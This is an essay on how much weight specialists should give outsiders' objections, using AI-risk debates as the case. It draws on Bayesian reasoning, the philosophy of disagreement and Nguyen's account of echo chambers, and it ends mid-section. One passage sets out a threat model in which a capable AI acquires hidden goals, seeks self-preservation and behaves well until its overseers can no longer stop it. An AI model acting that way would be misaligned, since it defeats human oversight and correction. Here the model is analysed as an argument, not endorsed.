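# "You lack the context": telling a real knowledge gap from a defence against all criticism

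## What the reply says, and why it is often right

Specialists in every field hear criticism from outsiders, and they often respond with an appeal to missing background, saying that the objection fails or needs no answer because the critic lacks knowledge that insiders have. Physicists say this to amateurs with theories of everything. People who study risks from advanced AI say it too, and they have more occasion to than most, because their conclusions sound strange and few outsiders have read the long written exchanges that contain their arguments.

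In an invented example, a hospital engineer goes to a public talk where an AI safety researcher argues that a sufficiently capable AI system might resist shutdown. She says that every machine she has maintained has a breaker, and that somebody would pull it if a system misbehaved. The researcher replies that his field dealt with this years ago and that she should read about instrumental convergence first. When she asks what in that reading would change her mind, he says it is hard to explain without the context.

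His field is small and young. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, developed much of the early argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Much of the debate since then has taken place on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, and on the Alignment Forum, a more technical sister site that restricts who may post. The same community includes other non-profits, such as Redwood Research, and the safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. *Most smart and skilled people are outside of the EA* reports 588 respondents to the 2023 LessWrong survey and 3,567 to the 2022 effective altruism survey, so each group has at least that many members. Members disagree about the danger.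 Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is close to certain, while Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who has disputed his arguments at length, put the chance at around 5 per cent in 2023.

### Three claims under one phrase

"You lack the context" can mean that somebody has already answered the objection. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, the writer Richard Hanania put a newcomer's question to Robin Hanson, an economist who has argued with Yudkowsky about AI for well over a decade. He asked why the programmers can't just tell the system "don't make us regret this". Hanson suggested reading the instruction very literally, and Hanania saw at once that a system that killed everyone would leave nobody to regret anything. Hanson added that it might also rearrange people's brains. The exchange took a minute and required no prior reading. Hanson himself gives less than a 1 per cent chance to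 a sudden AI takeoff that ends the world, so one can know the standard answer without accepting the conclusion. The answer also may not be good enough. Hanania had already pointed out that a system able to manipulate people must understand them rather well, and a system that takes instructions so literally does not obviously have that understanding.

Insiders often know the standard objections better than the people who raise them. The Slate Star Codex blog essay *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* argues that it would be odd if practically everyone except economists knew what was wrong with economics. According to the essay, economists invented most of these complaints themselves, and younger ones used them against their elders, mostly won, and moved on, while the public kept repeating them. If so, the complaints were sound when economists first made them, and "we have heard that before" does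 not by itself show that an objection was ever wrong.

The reply can also mean that the critic has misread a term. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk, and one named the idea that artificial general intelligence will develop consciousness and try to eliminate humans, as in the films. Most researchers who worry about AI would also reject that idea. When they say that a system "wants" something, they mean that it steers towards an outcome and finds ways round obstacles, whether or not it experiences anything. The objection that machines have no feelings therefore doesn't address their concern, and a two-sentence definition is enough to explain why.

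Or the reply can mean that the critic cannot judge the matter at all. This is a claim about the person, and it leaves the objection unexamined. It is sometimes fair, since nobody can check a proof in a branch of mathematics they have never studied. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy making a similar point, that AI researchers are mostly experts in some subfield, not in AI safety. This is a good reason not to take a machine learning professor's word as final, but a poor reason to skip the professor's argument, if there is one. The three claims also commit the speaker to different things. A researcher who says that an answer exists can point to it, and one who says that the engineer has misread a word can define the word, but one who says that the engineer cannot judge has given her nothing to look up.

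### Inferential distance

The best case for the reply rests on inferential distance, the number of steps of argument and background a listener must take in before a claim makes sense. Yudkowsky described it in a 2007 essay, *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, using the example of hunter-gatherer bands of at most 200 people, without writing, in which everyone shared the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but didn't have to explain what an oasis is. In such a band, anyone who made a claim with no visible support or failed to see the obvious was a liar or an idiot. Yudkowsky suggests that people still judge each other this way, although a modern discipline's conclusions may be a hundred steps from anything its listeners know.

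His example is a biologist who defends evolution by calling it the simplest explanation. Physicists find this very persuasive because they learn a history, from Newton to Einstein, in which simple theories kept winning. Most other people find it only mildly interesting and conclude that the biologist is arrogant, while the biologist, whose argument seemed decisive but failed, concludes that they are idiots. Usually the explainer has gone back one step in the explanation when the listener needed two or more.

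Yudkowsky gives no evidence for his conjecture about prehistory, but anyone who has taught will recognise the failure he describes. More importantly, he makes the explainer responsible for being understood. A clear argument has to start from what the audience already accepts: "If you don't recurse far enough, you're just talking to yourself." He also warns speakers against hinting that they have special background knowledge, as the researcher at the talk did, because the audience will only find them condescending.

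He would have had to give the engineer the argument about losing control of an AI system. It has many versions, and a short one has four steps.

1. Developers train AI systems by rewarding results, and on long, difficult tasks the systems that get results are those that pursue goals and work around obstacles.
2. Good results in training do not reveal which goal a system has acquired, because many different goals would produce the same good results there.
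3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, holds resources and keeps its goal unaltered, so systems with very different goals will tend to seek these same things. This is instrumental convergence.
4. A system much more capable than its overseers would foresee their attempts to stop it, and could behave well until those attempts no longer worked.

The conclusion is that humanity could permanently lose control to a system that nobody designed to be hostile. People dispute every one of these steps, but to someone who has missed just one, the whole argument looks absurd, and each gap produces its own sensible-sounding objection. Without the claim about instrumental convergence, the argument seems to give a freight-scheduling program a survival instinct that nobody put there. Someone who has never met the claim about training wonders why the developers don't simply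 give the system a decent goal. Someone who hasn't met the claim that the system could see the engineer coming assumes she can just shut it off at the breaker.

The same objection can come from someone who knows the step and rejects it. Hanania gave Hanson his own version of the argument, in which intelligence lies on a scale, a lesser mind cannot foresee what a greater one will do, and a clever enough system can improve itself repeatedly. When Hanania asked for the weakest step, Hanson rejected the speed of self-improvement that the argument assumes. He said that firms are already more capable than any individual human and improve themselves, yet none improves fast enough to take over the world.

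### How real the gap is

Field's survey gives some idea of how often people in AI lack the background. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. Of these, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. For scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 58 per cent, and for the alignment problem itself 33 per cent. Only 2 per cent were in that position with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. (Field's abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. His results show that 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, which is a different thing.)

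Experts unfamiliar with AI safety concepts were also less worried. The questionnaire included the engineer's objection that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, and 35 per cent of these experts agreed with it. Agreement was 15 per cent among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and 41 per cent among the rest. So it is reasonable for a safety researcher to guess that a sceptical machine learning professor has never met the core arguments.

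It is still a guess. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and perhaps ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey. People can also know the idea without knowing the term: 51 per cent of respondents agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" refers to, though most of them did not know the phrase. The safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with machine learning concepts such as Markov random fields, so a professor could have told them that they lacked context too. Few others have measured any of this. *Views on AI Existential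 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which describes a survey at a Harvard book talk, notes that little work compares audiences by their prior familiarity with the subject.

Field takes his results to suggest that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The economist Philip Trammell described another way the same pattern can arise, in a blog post that Noosphere89 (2025) quoted on LessWrong in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*. When people hear a first round of arguments for a surprising claim, those who find it weak leave, and those who find it compelling stay for the next round. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the arguments in depth believe the claim, because the others have already left.

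Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people start on a four-step argument, and at each step a fifth of the listeners reject it and leave. Then 512 hear the last step and 410 accept it, so four in five of those who have "engaged with the whole argument" are believers. If all 1,000 had stayed and rejected steps at the same rate, 590 would have rejected at least one. Each doubter also looks wrong to insiders, because four-fifths of the people who heard the step she rejected accepted it. This happens whether or not the conclusion is true. A community can therefore honestly say that nearly everyone who knows the material agrees with it, and the engineer should not be very impressed.

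### Insider language

Specialised vocabulary makes people leave a discussion sooner. Hanson told Hanania that a common pattern appears when a small group comes to hold a view that looks unlikely on its face. The members develop a detailed discussion, introduce terms and concepts, hold meetings and invite one another to speak. Outsiders ask whether the idea is plausible at all, and the insiders resent that nobody engages with their specifics. Pope cited this observation in his point-by-point reply to Yudkowsky and put it more sharply, saying that the group develops an internal language that sceptical outsiders usually do not bother to learn.

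Hanson's illustration was people who believe the official account of the September 11 attacks is false, with their particular buildings and pieces of testimony. The comparison is unkind and proves less than it seems to, since a group that had found something true and surprising would also need new words for it. But Hanson does establish that some objections need no insider vocabulary. His main objection is that, historically, innovations have nearly always made modest, local differences, and he knows of no case in which one obscure venture outgrew the rest of the world before anyone could react. There may be a good answer to that, but "You don't know our terminology" isn't one, because the objection doesn't use any.

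### When the reply stops saying anything

Yudkowsky also named the emptiest form of the reply. He called it a fully general counterargument, because it works equally well against any objection, true or false, and so gives no reason to reject a particular one. In another 2007 essay, *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, he describes explaining to an acquaintance how clever people use their skill in argument to defend what they already believe. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man accused him of being a sophisticated arguer, without identifying any sophisticated argument or any flaw.

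"You lack the context" becomes a diagnosis of the critic as soon as the speaker declines to say which context. People on both sides of the AI-risk debate diagnose their opponents. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks speakers' opinions on AI risk into chains of claims, lists one speaker who attributed talk of existential risk to male status anxiety, and six who argued that complacency and denial are delaying safety work. Either diagnosis might be correct about somebody, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether the breaker works.

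Greater knowledge does not protect against the habit either. Yudkowsky's essay cites experiments by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which politically knowledgeable people were more prone to biased evaluation of arguments, because they knew more that they could use against claims they did not want to hear. Having read everything may help an insider judge an objection, but it also makes the objection easier to dismiss.

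Suppose the engineer spends a month on the reading and still thinks that people would pull the breaker. The researcher tells her that anyone who had really understood the material would see the problem, so she can't have understood it. This self-sealing defence turns every objection into a further reason to ignore objectors. It is worse than a fully general counterargument because it lowers her standing each time she speaks, rather than leaving it unchanged. A community that teaches its members to hear all outsiders this way is starting to become what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls an echo chamber.

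Hanson thinks something like this happens around AI risk. He told Hanania that when a prominent outsider dismisses the subject without knowing the details, insiders take the ignorance as support for their own view. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he complained that insiders rush to say "you don't understand" to high-status people who make a quip on a conference panel, but engage very little with the longest-standing and most thoughtful critics. He was describing his own treatment, so he is hardly neutral.

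In a reply to Noosphere89, the LessWrong commenter Raemon described going through the same thing. For a while he had held back from fully accepting the arguments about AI risk because he thought clever people might argue him into something false. Over four years, reading critics, including "people like Hanson", helped change his mind because they did not seem to understand or address the main points. This reasoning need not be self-sealing, since Raemon read the replies before judging them and could have come away with the opposite impression. He also says that some more recent critics have dealt with most of the real points, though they have not persuaded him that the risk is small. Noosphere89 granted that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim, but thought the filter on who stays to argue was so strong that one can learn only a little from such criticism.

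Hanson, who has been in this argument since before LessWrong existed, considers himself one of the critics whom insiders neglect, but at least one careful insider thinks he missed the point. He would hear the same words, "you don't understand", in either case. How can one tell whether a critic who hears them is missing something in particular, or whether anyone who disagreed would have been told the same?

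## How much an objection from an underinformed critic should count

The researcher at the talk can learn something from the engineer's objection before he knows whether she is informed. He only needs a rough idea of how often informed and uninformed people object to good arguments and to bad ones.

A critic's hit rate is how often she objects when an argument is flawed, and her false-alarm rate is how often she objects when it is sound. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how far her objection should move a belief. Someone who objects to everything objects equally often to flawed and sound arguments, so her ratio is 1 and her objections carry no information. The philosopher Roger White, in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), describes this as using a person's beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts.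 Economists have modelled newspapers similarly. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) cites a model of media bias by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro in which people do not know whether a news source is of high or low quality.

### One objection

The numbers in this example are invented. The researcher thinks there is a 0.30 chance that his argument has a serious flaw. Critics who know the background object with probability 0.8 if the argument is flawed and 0.2 if it is sound. Critics who don't know it object with probability 0.7 either way, because the conclusion itself sounds absurd to them.

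In odds, a 0.30 chance that the argument is flawed is 3 to 7. An informed critic objects to a flawed argument with probability 0.8 and to a sound one with probability 0.2, so her objection has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the odds to 12 to 7, a chance of 0.63. An uninformed critic objects with probability 0.7 in both cases, so her objection has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. If the engineer is equally likely to be informed or uninformed, she objects to a flawed argument with probability 0.75 (the average of 0.8 and 0.7) and to a sound one with probability 0.45 (the average of 0.2 and 0.7). The ratio is then five-thirds, which raises the odds to 5 to 7, a chance of 0.42.

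An objection from a critic who may well be ignorant still counts, and it counts for more if the researcher finds that she knows the background. Suppose he has a test that informed critics pass with probability 0.9 and uninformed ones with probability 0.2, though real tests may not be this accurate. If she passes, the probability that she is informed rises from 0.50 to 0.82, and her objection then raises the probability that he is wrong from 0.30 to 0.54.

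| Critic who objects | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a flaw (was 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.63 |
| Uninformed | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Equally likely to be either | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| The same, after passing the test | 0.78 | 0.29 | 2.69 | 0.54 |
| The same, after failing the test | 0.71 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 0.32 |

These figures reflect only the fact that somebody objects. If the engineer says which step fails and why, the researcher can check that step himself. If the objection is sound, it should count in full even if the engineer has read nothing.

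### What the objection shows about the critic

Her objection should also make the researcher think she is more likely to be uninformed. On his numbers, informed critics object to this argument 38 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), and uninformed critics 70 per cent of the time. If she was equally likely to be either before she spoke, the chance that she is uninformed is now 0.70 / (0.38 + 0.70), or about 0.65. So insiders who hear an objection are reasoning correctly when they suspect that the speaker hasn't done the reading.

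*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) draws a similar inference about real experts from Field's survey, concluding that they disagree about catastrophe partly because some have had less exposure to AI safety ideas than others. A correlation can't establish that cause, though it might still favour the insiders a little, since in the example 78 per cent of objectors are uninformed if the argument is sound and only 47 per cent if it is flawed. But if unconvinced people leave early, as in the filter Trammell described, the same correlation would appear whether the argument is sound or flawed.

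The researcher's error is to round the 0.65 probability that an objector is uninformed up to 1. If he treats objecting as proof of ignorance, he gives every objector a likelihood ratio of 1, including the informed critic who should have moved him to 0.63. By his own numbers, even if he were certain that the argument was sound, he could be only 78 per cent sure that an objector was uninformed, because informed people object to sound arguments a fifth of the time.

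A subtler error is to count the 0.65 twice. The researcher might lower his opinion of the engineer because she objected, then use this lower opinion to weigh the same objection, which gives 0.38 instead of 0.42. But the 0.42 already accounts for her probable ignorance. It combines a 0.35 chance that she is informed, in which case the probability of a flaw is 0.63, with a 0.65 chance that she isn't, in which case it is 0.30. If she repeats herself and he marks her down each time, the weight he gives her objection falls towards zero.

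Some formal models of trust make this mistake too. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson in which a listener revises both his belief in a claim and his trust in the speaker. If he gives the claim probability p and expects the speaker to be right with probability t, her assertion changes the claim's probability to tp / (tp + (1 − t)(1 − p)). A second equation lowers t when she asserts something he thinks unlikely.

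Suppose the critic is a complete stranger, so he thinks every level of reliability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and t, his trust in her, starts at 0.5. When she says his argument is flawed, p, his probability that it is flawed, stays at 0.30, but t drops to 0.43. He now expects her to be wrong more often than right, so her second objection lowers p to 0.25 and makes him more confident in his argument. If he had updated p and t together, as exact probability theory requires, p would still be 0.30 after both objections. The drop to 0.25 comes entirely from counting his initial doubt about her claim twice, once against the claim and again against her.

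### Several objections

If five critics object independently, and each is as likely to be informed as not, the researcher multiplies the odds of a flaw by five-thirds for each objection. This raises the chance of a flaw from 0.30 to about 0.85. Under the faulty rule, the chance stays at 0.30 however many critics object.

Each critic also becomes less likely to be uninformed as the objections accumulate. After one objection, the speaker was 65 per cent likely to be uninformed. After five, the figure for any one critic is back down to 51 per cent, because they are now much more likely to be objecting to a real flaw. *Disagreement and Public Controversy* (Christensen, 2014) draws on the philosopher Maja Spener to make a related point about disputes between groups. One can suppose that a single friend was drunk, joking or not paying attention, but it would be ridiculous to suppose this of all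 ten professors on one side and none of the ten on the other.

"Independently" is a strong condition. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* defines partly reliable sources as independent when, given whether the claim is true, each source's report is unaffected by what the others report. Critics of AI risk often don't meet this condition, because many have read the same few articles. If the engineer and four colleagues all repeat one newspaper column, the researcher has heard one objection, and his estimate should be 0.42. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) accounts for this by counting each original observation once, however many later reports derive from it.

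Critics who reach their judgments separately can still share a gap in their knowledge. Suppose the five went through the same training, so that either all of them know the background or none does. Their five objections then bring the researcher to 0.56, which is higher than one objection would but much lower than 0.85. The same discount applies to insiders who agree with each other after learning the subject from the same essays.

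### Why agreement has to count as well

Before the engineer speaks, the researcher should put the probability that she will object at 0.54. If she objects, he should raise his estimate from 0.30 to 0.42. If she agrees with him, he should lower it to 0.16, because a critic who might have objected did not. The average of the two new estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, equals his original 0.30.

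Conservation of expected evidence, which Yudkowsky wrote about in 2007, requires that the average of one's possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, equal one's present belief. If the average were higher, a researcher could become more confident in his argument just by deciding to ask someone about it. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a LessWrong reference page, adds that the size of the shifts must balance as well as their direction, so a likely piece of weak evidence one way goes with an unlikely piece of strong evidence the other way. Insiders who expect nearly every outsider to object are therefore right to be hardly moved by one more objection, but an outsider who agrees should move them a good deal.

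A community that gives objections no weight is assuming that the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, meaning critics object equally often whether the argument is flawed or sound. Critics must then also stay quiet equally often in both cases, so their agreement is no evidence either. Suppose the researcher keeps his probability that the argument is flawed at 0.30 when people object but lowers it to 0.16 when they agree. His expected later probability is 0.24, so he plans to grow more confident in the argument whether or not it is flawed.

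When reading a survey, it is easy to discount uninformed critics but still count uninformed supporters. In Field's survey, 78 per cent of experts agreed or strongly agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many of the same experts did not know the basic concepts of AI safety. Someone who discounts the sceptics in that sample because they haven't learned the material cannot cite the 78 per cent as expert support without first removing the people who agreed but hadn't learned it either.

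One conversation will rarely expose the inconsistency, since a person either objects or agrees and nobody sees how the other answer would have been received. Friedrich Spee, a seventeenth-century Jesuit, heard the confessions of many women tried for witchcraft, which allowed him to notice that the courts took whatever the accused said or did as proof of guilt.

### The independence requirement

The calculation depends on its starting figures, and the researcher could cheat in choosing them. If he rates the engineer as almost certainly uninformed on the grounds that she is wrong about the breaker, he has assumed the answer to the question she raised.

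In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, the philosopher David Christensen states the independence requirement: when deciding how seriously to take someone's contrary belief, one should not rely on the reasoning behind one's own. His standard example is two friends with equally good records who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. The first friend can't use his own answer as evidence that the other made a mistake this time. He should become much less confident in $43, even if it is right.

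The rule still allows many reasons for discounting people's opinions. In Christensen's paper on public controversy, a man at a school music contest thinks that Kirsten played better than Aksel, then learns that the neighbour who disagrees is Aksel's father. He can discount the father's opinion because his beliefs about parents don't depend on how he judged the two performances. Similarly, the researcher can discount the engineer's opinion because the engineer has never studied AI, but not because the researcher thinks the engineer is wrong about breakers.

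*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) shows what follows if people may favour their own judgement whenever they disagree with an equal. Suppose two people of equal skill judge a long series of horse races, and nobody tells them the results. If one of them is entitled to be 70 per cent confident of being right each time they differ, then after many races he will be nearly certain that he is the better judge, even though he has learned only that they disagree.

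### Disputes that do show incompetence

Sometimes, though, the disagreement itself seems to be good evidence against the other person. Suppose the first friend works out the bill on paper, repeats it on a calculator, checks it several ways, and still gets $43. If the other friend then says $45, he can reasonably suspect that something has gone wrong with her. Elga discusses another case, in which one friend gets $28 for a modest dinner and the other gets $280. Jennifer Lackey and Ernest Sosa argue that cases of near-certainty like these refute the independence requirement, because the only evidence against the friend is her answer.

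Christensen replies that the first friend's suspicion of the second doesn't depend on the answer he got. Two careful people who have each checked a simple sum several times almost never disagree, so if they do, one of them is probably confused, drunk or joking. He can rule out most of these explanations for himself but not for her, and he could have reasoned this way before he saw the bill. The requirement lets him consider their disagreement and how he reached his view, as long as he doesn't assume the view is correct.

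In Christensen's other example, everyone owns a different almanac. Of these almanacs, 99 per cent are right 98 per cent of the time, and the rest are right 1 per cent of the time. You have good reason to think that yours is one of the reliable ones. A stranger's almanac contradicts it on a yes-or-no question. If errors are independent, the chance that his almanac is unreliable rises from 1 per cent to 20 per cent, and your confidence in your own entry falls from 98 per cent to about 60. If the two almanacs also disagree about a second, unrelated fact, the chance that his is unreliable is 86 per cent. By the seventeenth disagreement in a row, you can safely go back to trusting your own almanac on all the disputed questions.

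The step from 0.50 to 0.65 is a milder inference of this kind, so the independence requirement does not rule it out entirely. But part of the step depends on the researcher's opinion of his own argument, because he used his 0.30 chance of a flaw to work out how often informed critics object. If he started from even odds of a flaw instead, the objection would raise the chance that the engineer is uninformed from 0.50 to 0.58. The rest of the rise to 0.65 comes from his existing belief that she is probably wrong.

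This matters less than it might seem, because he doesn't need the 0.65 to weigh her objection. The likelihood ratio of five-thirds depends only on how informed and uninformed critics behave and on how likely she was to be either. If he gets those figures without using the disputed argument, his own opinion counts once, as the 0.30, and can't also lower her standing. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen also requires the believer to set aside his own confidence and ask how often someone in his position would be right. Probability theory does not allow for doubt about whether one has reasoned correctly from the evidence, and Christensen accepts that the resulting degrees of belief will not obey its rules. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that treating one's own reasoning as an instrument does not fully solve the problem.

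Insiders cannot use the almanac argument to dismiss the engineer, who disagrees with them about training, instrumental convergence and shutdown. The argument requires disagreements on unrelated matters, but these are steps in one chain of reasoning, so a single difference of outlook could produce all three. It also requires a prior reason to trust one's own almanac, and a researcher who has reached a conclusion by reasoning about systems that do not exist yet has nothing like a calculator to check it with.

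Elga is more lenient here. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. He says that even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she may still think Beth is probably wrong about it, because she thinks Beth is wrong about the related questions. The example is realistic, but the same reasoning would let any community with a large enough set of connected beliefs discount everyone who rejects the set. Christensen answers that Ann still knows many undisputed facts about Beth, such as whether she is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments.

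### When the critic really does lack evidence

Errol Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, argues against the requirement with a case much closer to "you lack the context". You have moved into a flat whose previous tenant, Adams, never told the post office that she had left. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, reasonably believes that Adams still lives there. You know that only you and your roommate do. Surely you can dismiss Priscilla's opinion because you know this, even though it is also why you disagree with her.

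A defender could reply that you may discount Priscilla because you have more evidence than she does, which is a fact about you and her, not about Adams. Lord finds this bizarre. He argues that if you can cite the fact that you have the evidence, you can also cite the evidence itself. He imagines a referee who stays silent while you say that you have more evidence but blows a whistle when you start to list it.

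Lord seems right about Priscilla, and his case is a problem for a rule meant to cover every disagreement. He also doubts a narrower rule that covers only people with the same evidence and equal reliability. None of this helps the researcher at the talk, who told the engineer he had more evidence but didn't list any.

Andrew Moon's *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) also offers counterexamples and then a revised principle. In one case, which Christensen retells, Cho, whom Boris knows to be reliable, tells him that Peggy is at the party and that if she is, Quinn is unreliable about where she is. Quinn then says that Peggy isn't there, and Boris ignores him. Moon thinks Boris is entitled to do this even though he relies on the disputed claim that Peggy is there. Christensen agrees, but only because Boris already had grounds to trust Cho and knew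 nothing special about Quinn.

Someone who learns both the argument about AI and a low opinion of its critics from the same teacher is in Boris's position, but may lack Boris's grounds for trust. That low opinion can be the main reason objections have little effect. Suppose the researcher had come to the talk believing that any outsider who objects is 95 per cent likely to be uninformed, perhaps because he had been warned that such people would contradict him (evidential preemption). Five independent objections would then have moved him only from 0.30 to 0.35.

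## How outsiders come to be discredited in advance

A researcher may believe that 95 per cent of outsiders who object are uninformed because he has met few outsiders, so nearly everyone he hears from agrees with him. Or he may believe it because people he trusts have told him so. Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, treats these as separate problems with separate remedies.

An epistemic bubble is a community that leaves out relevant voices, whether or not anyone intends it to. Nguyen imagines someone whose friends are all intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. He hears about every new development in opera and ballet but could fail to notice that his country is sliding into fascism. Contact with outsiders easily breaks a bubble, because its members have no particular reason to dismiss them. Members of an echo chamber may hear outsiders all the time, but they have learned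 to distrust them, so more exposure does nothing or makes things worse. Nguyen therefore argues that when American liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites, this is evidence only against bubbles, though some researchers have used it to argue that echo chambers are a myth.

He took the idea from the communication researchers Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, whose 2008 study covered the radio host Rush Limbaugh, other conservative talk radio and Fox News. They found that Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media so consistently that his followers had reason to doubt every source except him and a few others he approved of. Limbaugh also developed a private language, with new jargon and new meanings for familiar words, which set his audience apart. He had an explanation for every opposing view, and it usually attacked both the view and the integrity of whoever held it. According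 to Jamieson and Cappella, his listeners' beliefs could survive frequent contact with the other side.

Nguyen turns this into a definition with four parts.

1. Members trust one another much more than they trust non-members.
2. The gap comes from discrediting non-members and from raising the standing of members.
3. Membership requires general agreement with some core beliefs.
4. Those core beliefs include beliefs that support the gap in trust.

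Such a gap in trust between insiders and outsiders tends to widen by itself. Trusted insiders call outsiders unreliable, and members believe it because they trust the insiders. Members then ignore the people most likely to catch an insider in a mistake, so the insiders' record looks better than it is, and members are more likely to believe their next warning about outsiders. Nguyen thinks that in a healthy community, regular contradiction limits how far anyone trusts a single person, a limit that echo chambers lack.

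### Ignorance and malice

Nguyen uses "discrediting" to mean giving non-members a demerit "such as unreliability, epistemic maliciousness, or dishonesty". Telling a critic "you lack the context" counts as discrediting her, because a critic who lacks the background is unreliable on the subject. It still seems much milder than calling her malicious.

One difference is how her objection should affect the researcher's estimate that his argument is flawed. If she is merely ignorant, the estimate should stay at 0.30. If she is instead a saboteur who objects to 80 per cent of sound arguments and only 40 per cent of flawed ones, her objection should lower it to 0.18, so her attacks should reassure him. Ignorance is also confined to particular subjects. An engineer who knows nothing about instrumental convergence may know a great deal about breakers, and the researcher can rely on her for that, whereas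 Limbaugh's listeners had reason to think their opponents morally unsound and so untrustworthy in general. She can also cure her ignorance by reading, but people accused of malice have no similar remedy.

These differences disappear if an outsider can do nothing to stop being treated as ignorant. The engineer who spent a month on the reading was then told that she couldn't have understood it, which left a permanent mark against her. This was more polite than accusing her of bad faith, but she could do just as little about it.

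Nguyen objects to discrediting people solely because they are outsiders, whatever they know, but not to discrediting in general. He admits that if someone favours conversion therapy, he discredits them on every social and moral topic, and he thinks nobody could find their way among so many specialists without shortcuts like this. A researcher who infers from the engineer's never having studied AI that she lacks the background is using a shortcut that could be wrong about her. If he infers it from her being outside his circle, he is doing what members of an echo chamber do.

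### The AI-risk community and the definition

People who study AI risk seem to trust one another more than they trust outsiders on this subject. Hanson's complaint about the rush to say "you don't understand" describes that gap from the outsider's side. But some gap is reasonable, because Field's survey gives risk researchers grounds to expect less from machine learning authors on catastrophic risk. The distrust also looks fairly narrow, since a safety researcher who dismisses a professor's opinion about catastrophe will still use the professor's training methods.

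It is harder to say how the gap arose. Raemon lost confidence in the critics by reading them for four years, which is nearly the opposite of discrediting them in advance. But a newcomer can adopt Raemon's conclusion in five minutes, before reading any of the critics. Yudkowsky's early essays mostly discourage dismissing outsiders in advance, since they put the burden on the explainer. But they also gave members a ready explanation of why outsiders find their claims absurd, as Limbaugh did for his audience. As for raising insiders' standing, Yudkowsky's is high because he is a founder of both MIRI and LessWrong, but Pope still disputed his case.

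The requirement of agreement fits the community least well. Yudkowsky and Pope disagree widely about how likely catastrophe is, yet both belong to the debate. Noosphere89 published doubts on LessWrong itself about the "have they engaged with the arguments" reply. Members may still share a weaker core belief, that the danger deserves serious attention. Even Pope's 5 per cent would alarm most people. The filter Trammell described could also produce agreement without anyone requiring it, because unconvinced people leave. That would be a bubble, and the remedy would be to find the people who left.

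The four-step argument about losing control of AI contains no claims about critics, so it gives no reason to distrust them. Somebody could accept every step and still think the doubters are well informed. Limbaugh's picture of the world, by contrast, divided people into those on the right side and those actively opposed to it. Some members do hold unflattering beliefs about critics, such as that their doubts come from complacency or denial, but they could drop these beliefs and keep the argument.

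The community has the gap in trust and some of the discrediting, but probably lacks the other two parts. It looks more like a bubble in which some members have picked up an echo chamber's habits. The evidence for this is a few essays and interviews plus one survey, and Hanson, the main source for the case against the community, has a stake in the conclusion.

Nguyen has also found that, in every plausible real example, members treat outsiders' disagreement as confirmation of their beliefs, though this is not part of his definition. In his invented example, a cult leader teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control everybody outside the group, and that the ghosts will try to hide the truth by calling the group a cult. When an outsider does call it a cult, the leader seems to have been right.

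### Warnings about what critics will say

The leader's warning is an instance of evidential preemption. The philosopher Endre Begby introduced the term for cases where a speaker makes a claim and warns listeners that they will meet contrary evidence, which the speaker presents as misleading or already accounted for. The researcher's teacher might have said, "Engineers will tell you that someone can pull the plug, but a capable system would see that coming." In *Evidential Preemption*, Begby (2021) argues that such a warning can make it rational for a listener to discount the later evidence.

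Begby's argument starts from ordinary trust. If the researcher is justified in taking his teacher's word that AI is dangerous, he is also justified in assuming that the teacher formed this belief from a fair sample of the relevant evidence, including what engineers say about plugs. So he can't accept the teacher's conclusion while rejecting the teacher's assessment of the engineers. Begby recognises that this allows manipulation, which he calls "epistemic grooming", but he doesn't think all advance warnings about opposing claims are sinister. A doctor who tells new parents that they will come across frightening and false claims about vaccines is helping people who have no time to investigate each claim themselves.

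Begby's second argument is based on probability. A warning leads a person to expect contrary evidence, and evidence she fully expects changes her beliefs very little when it arrives.

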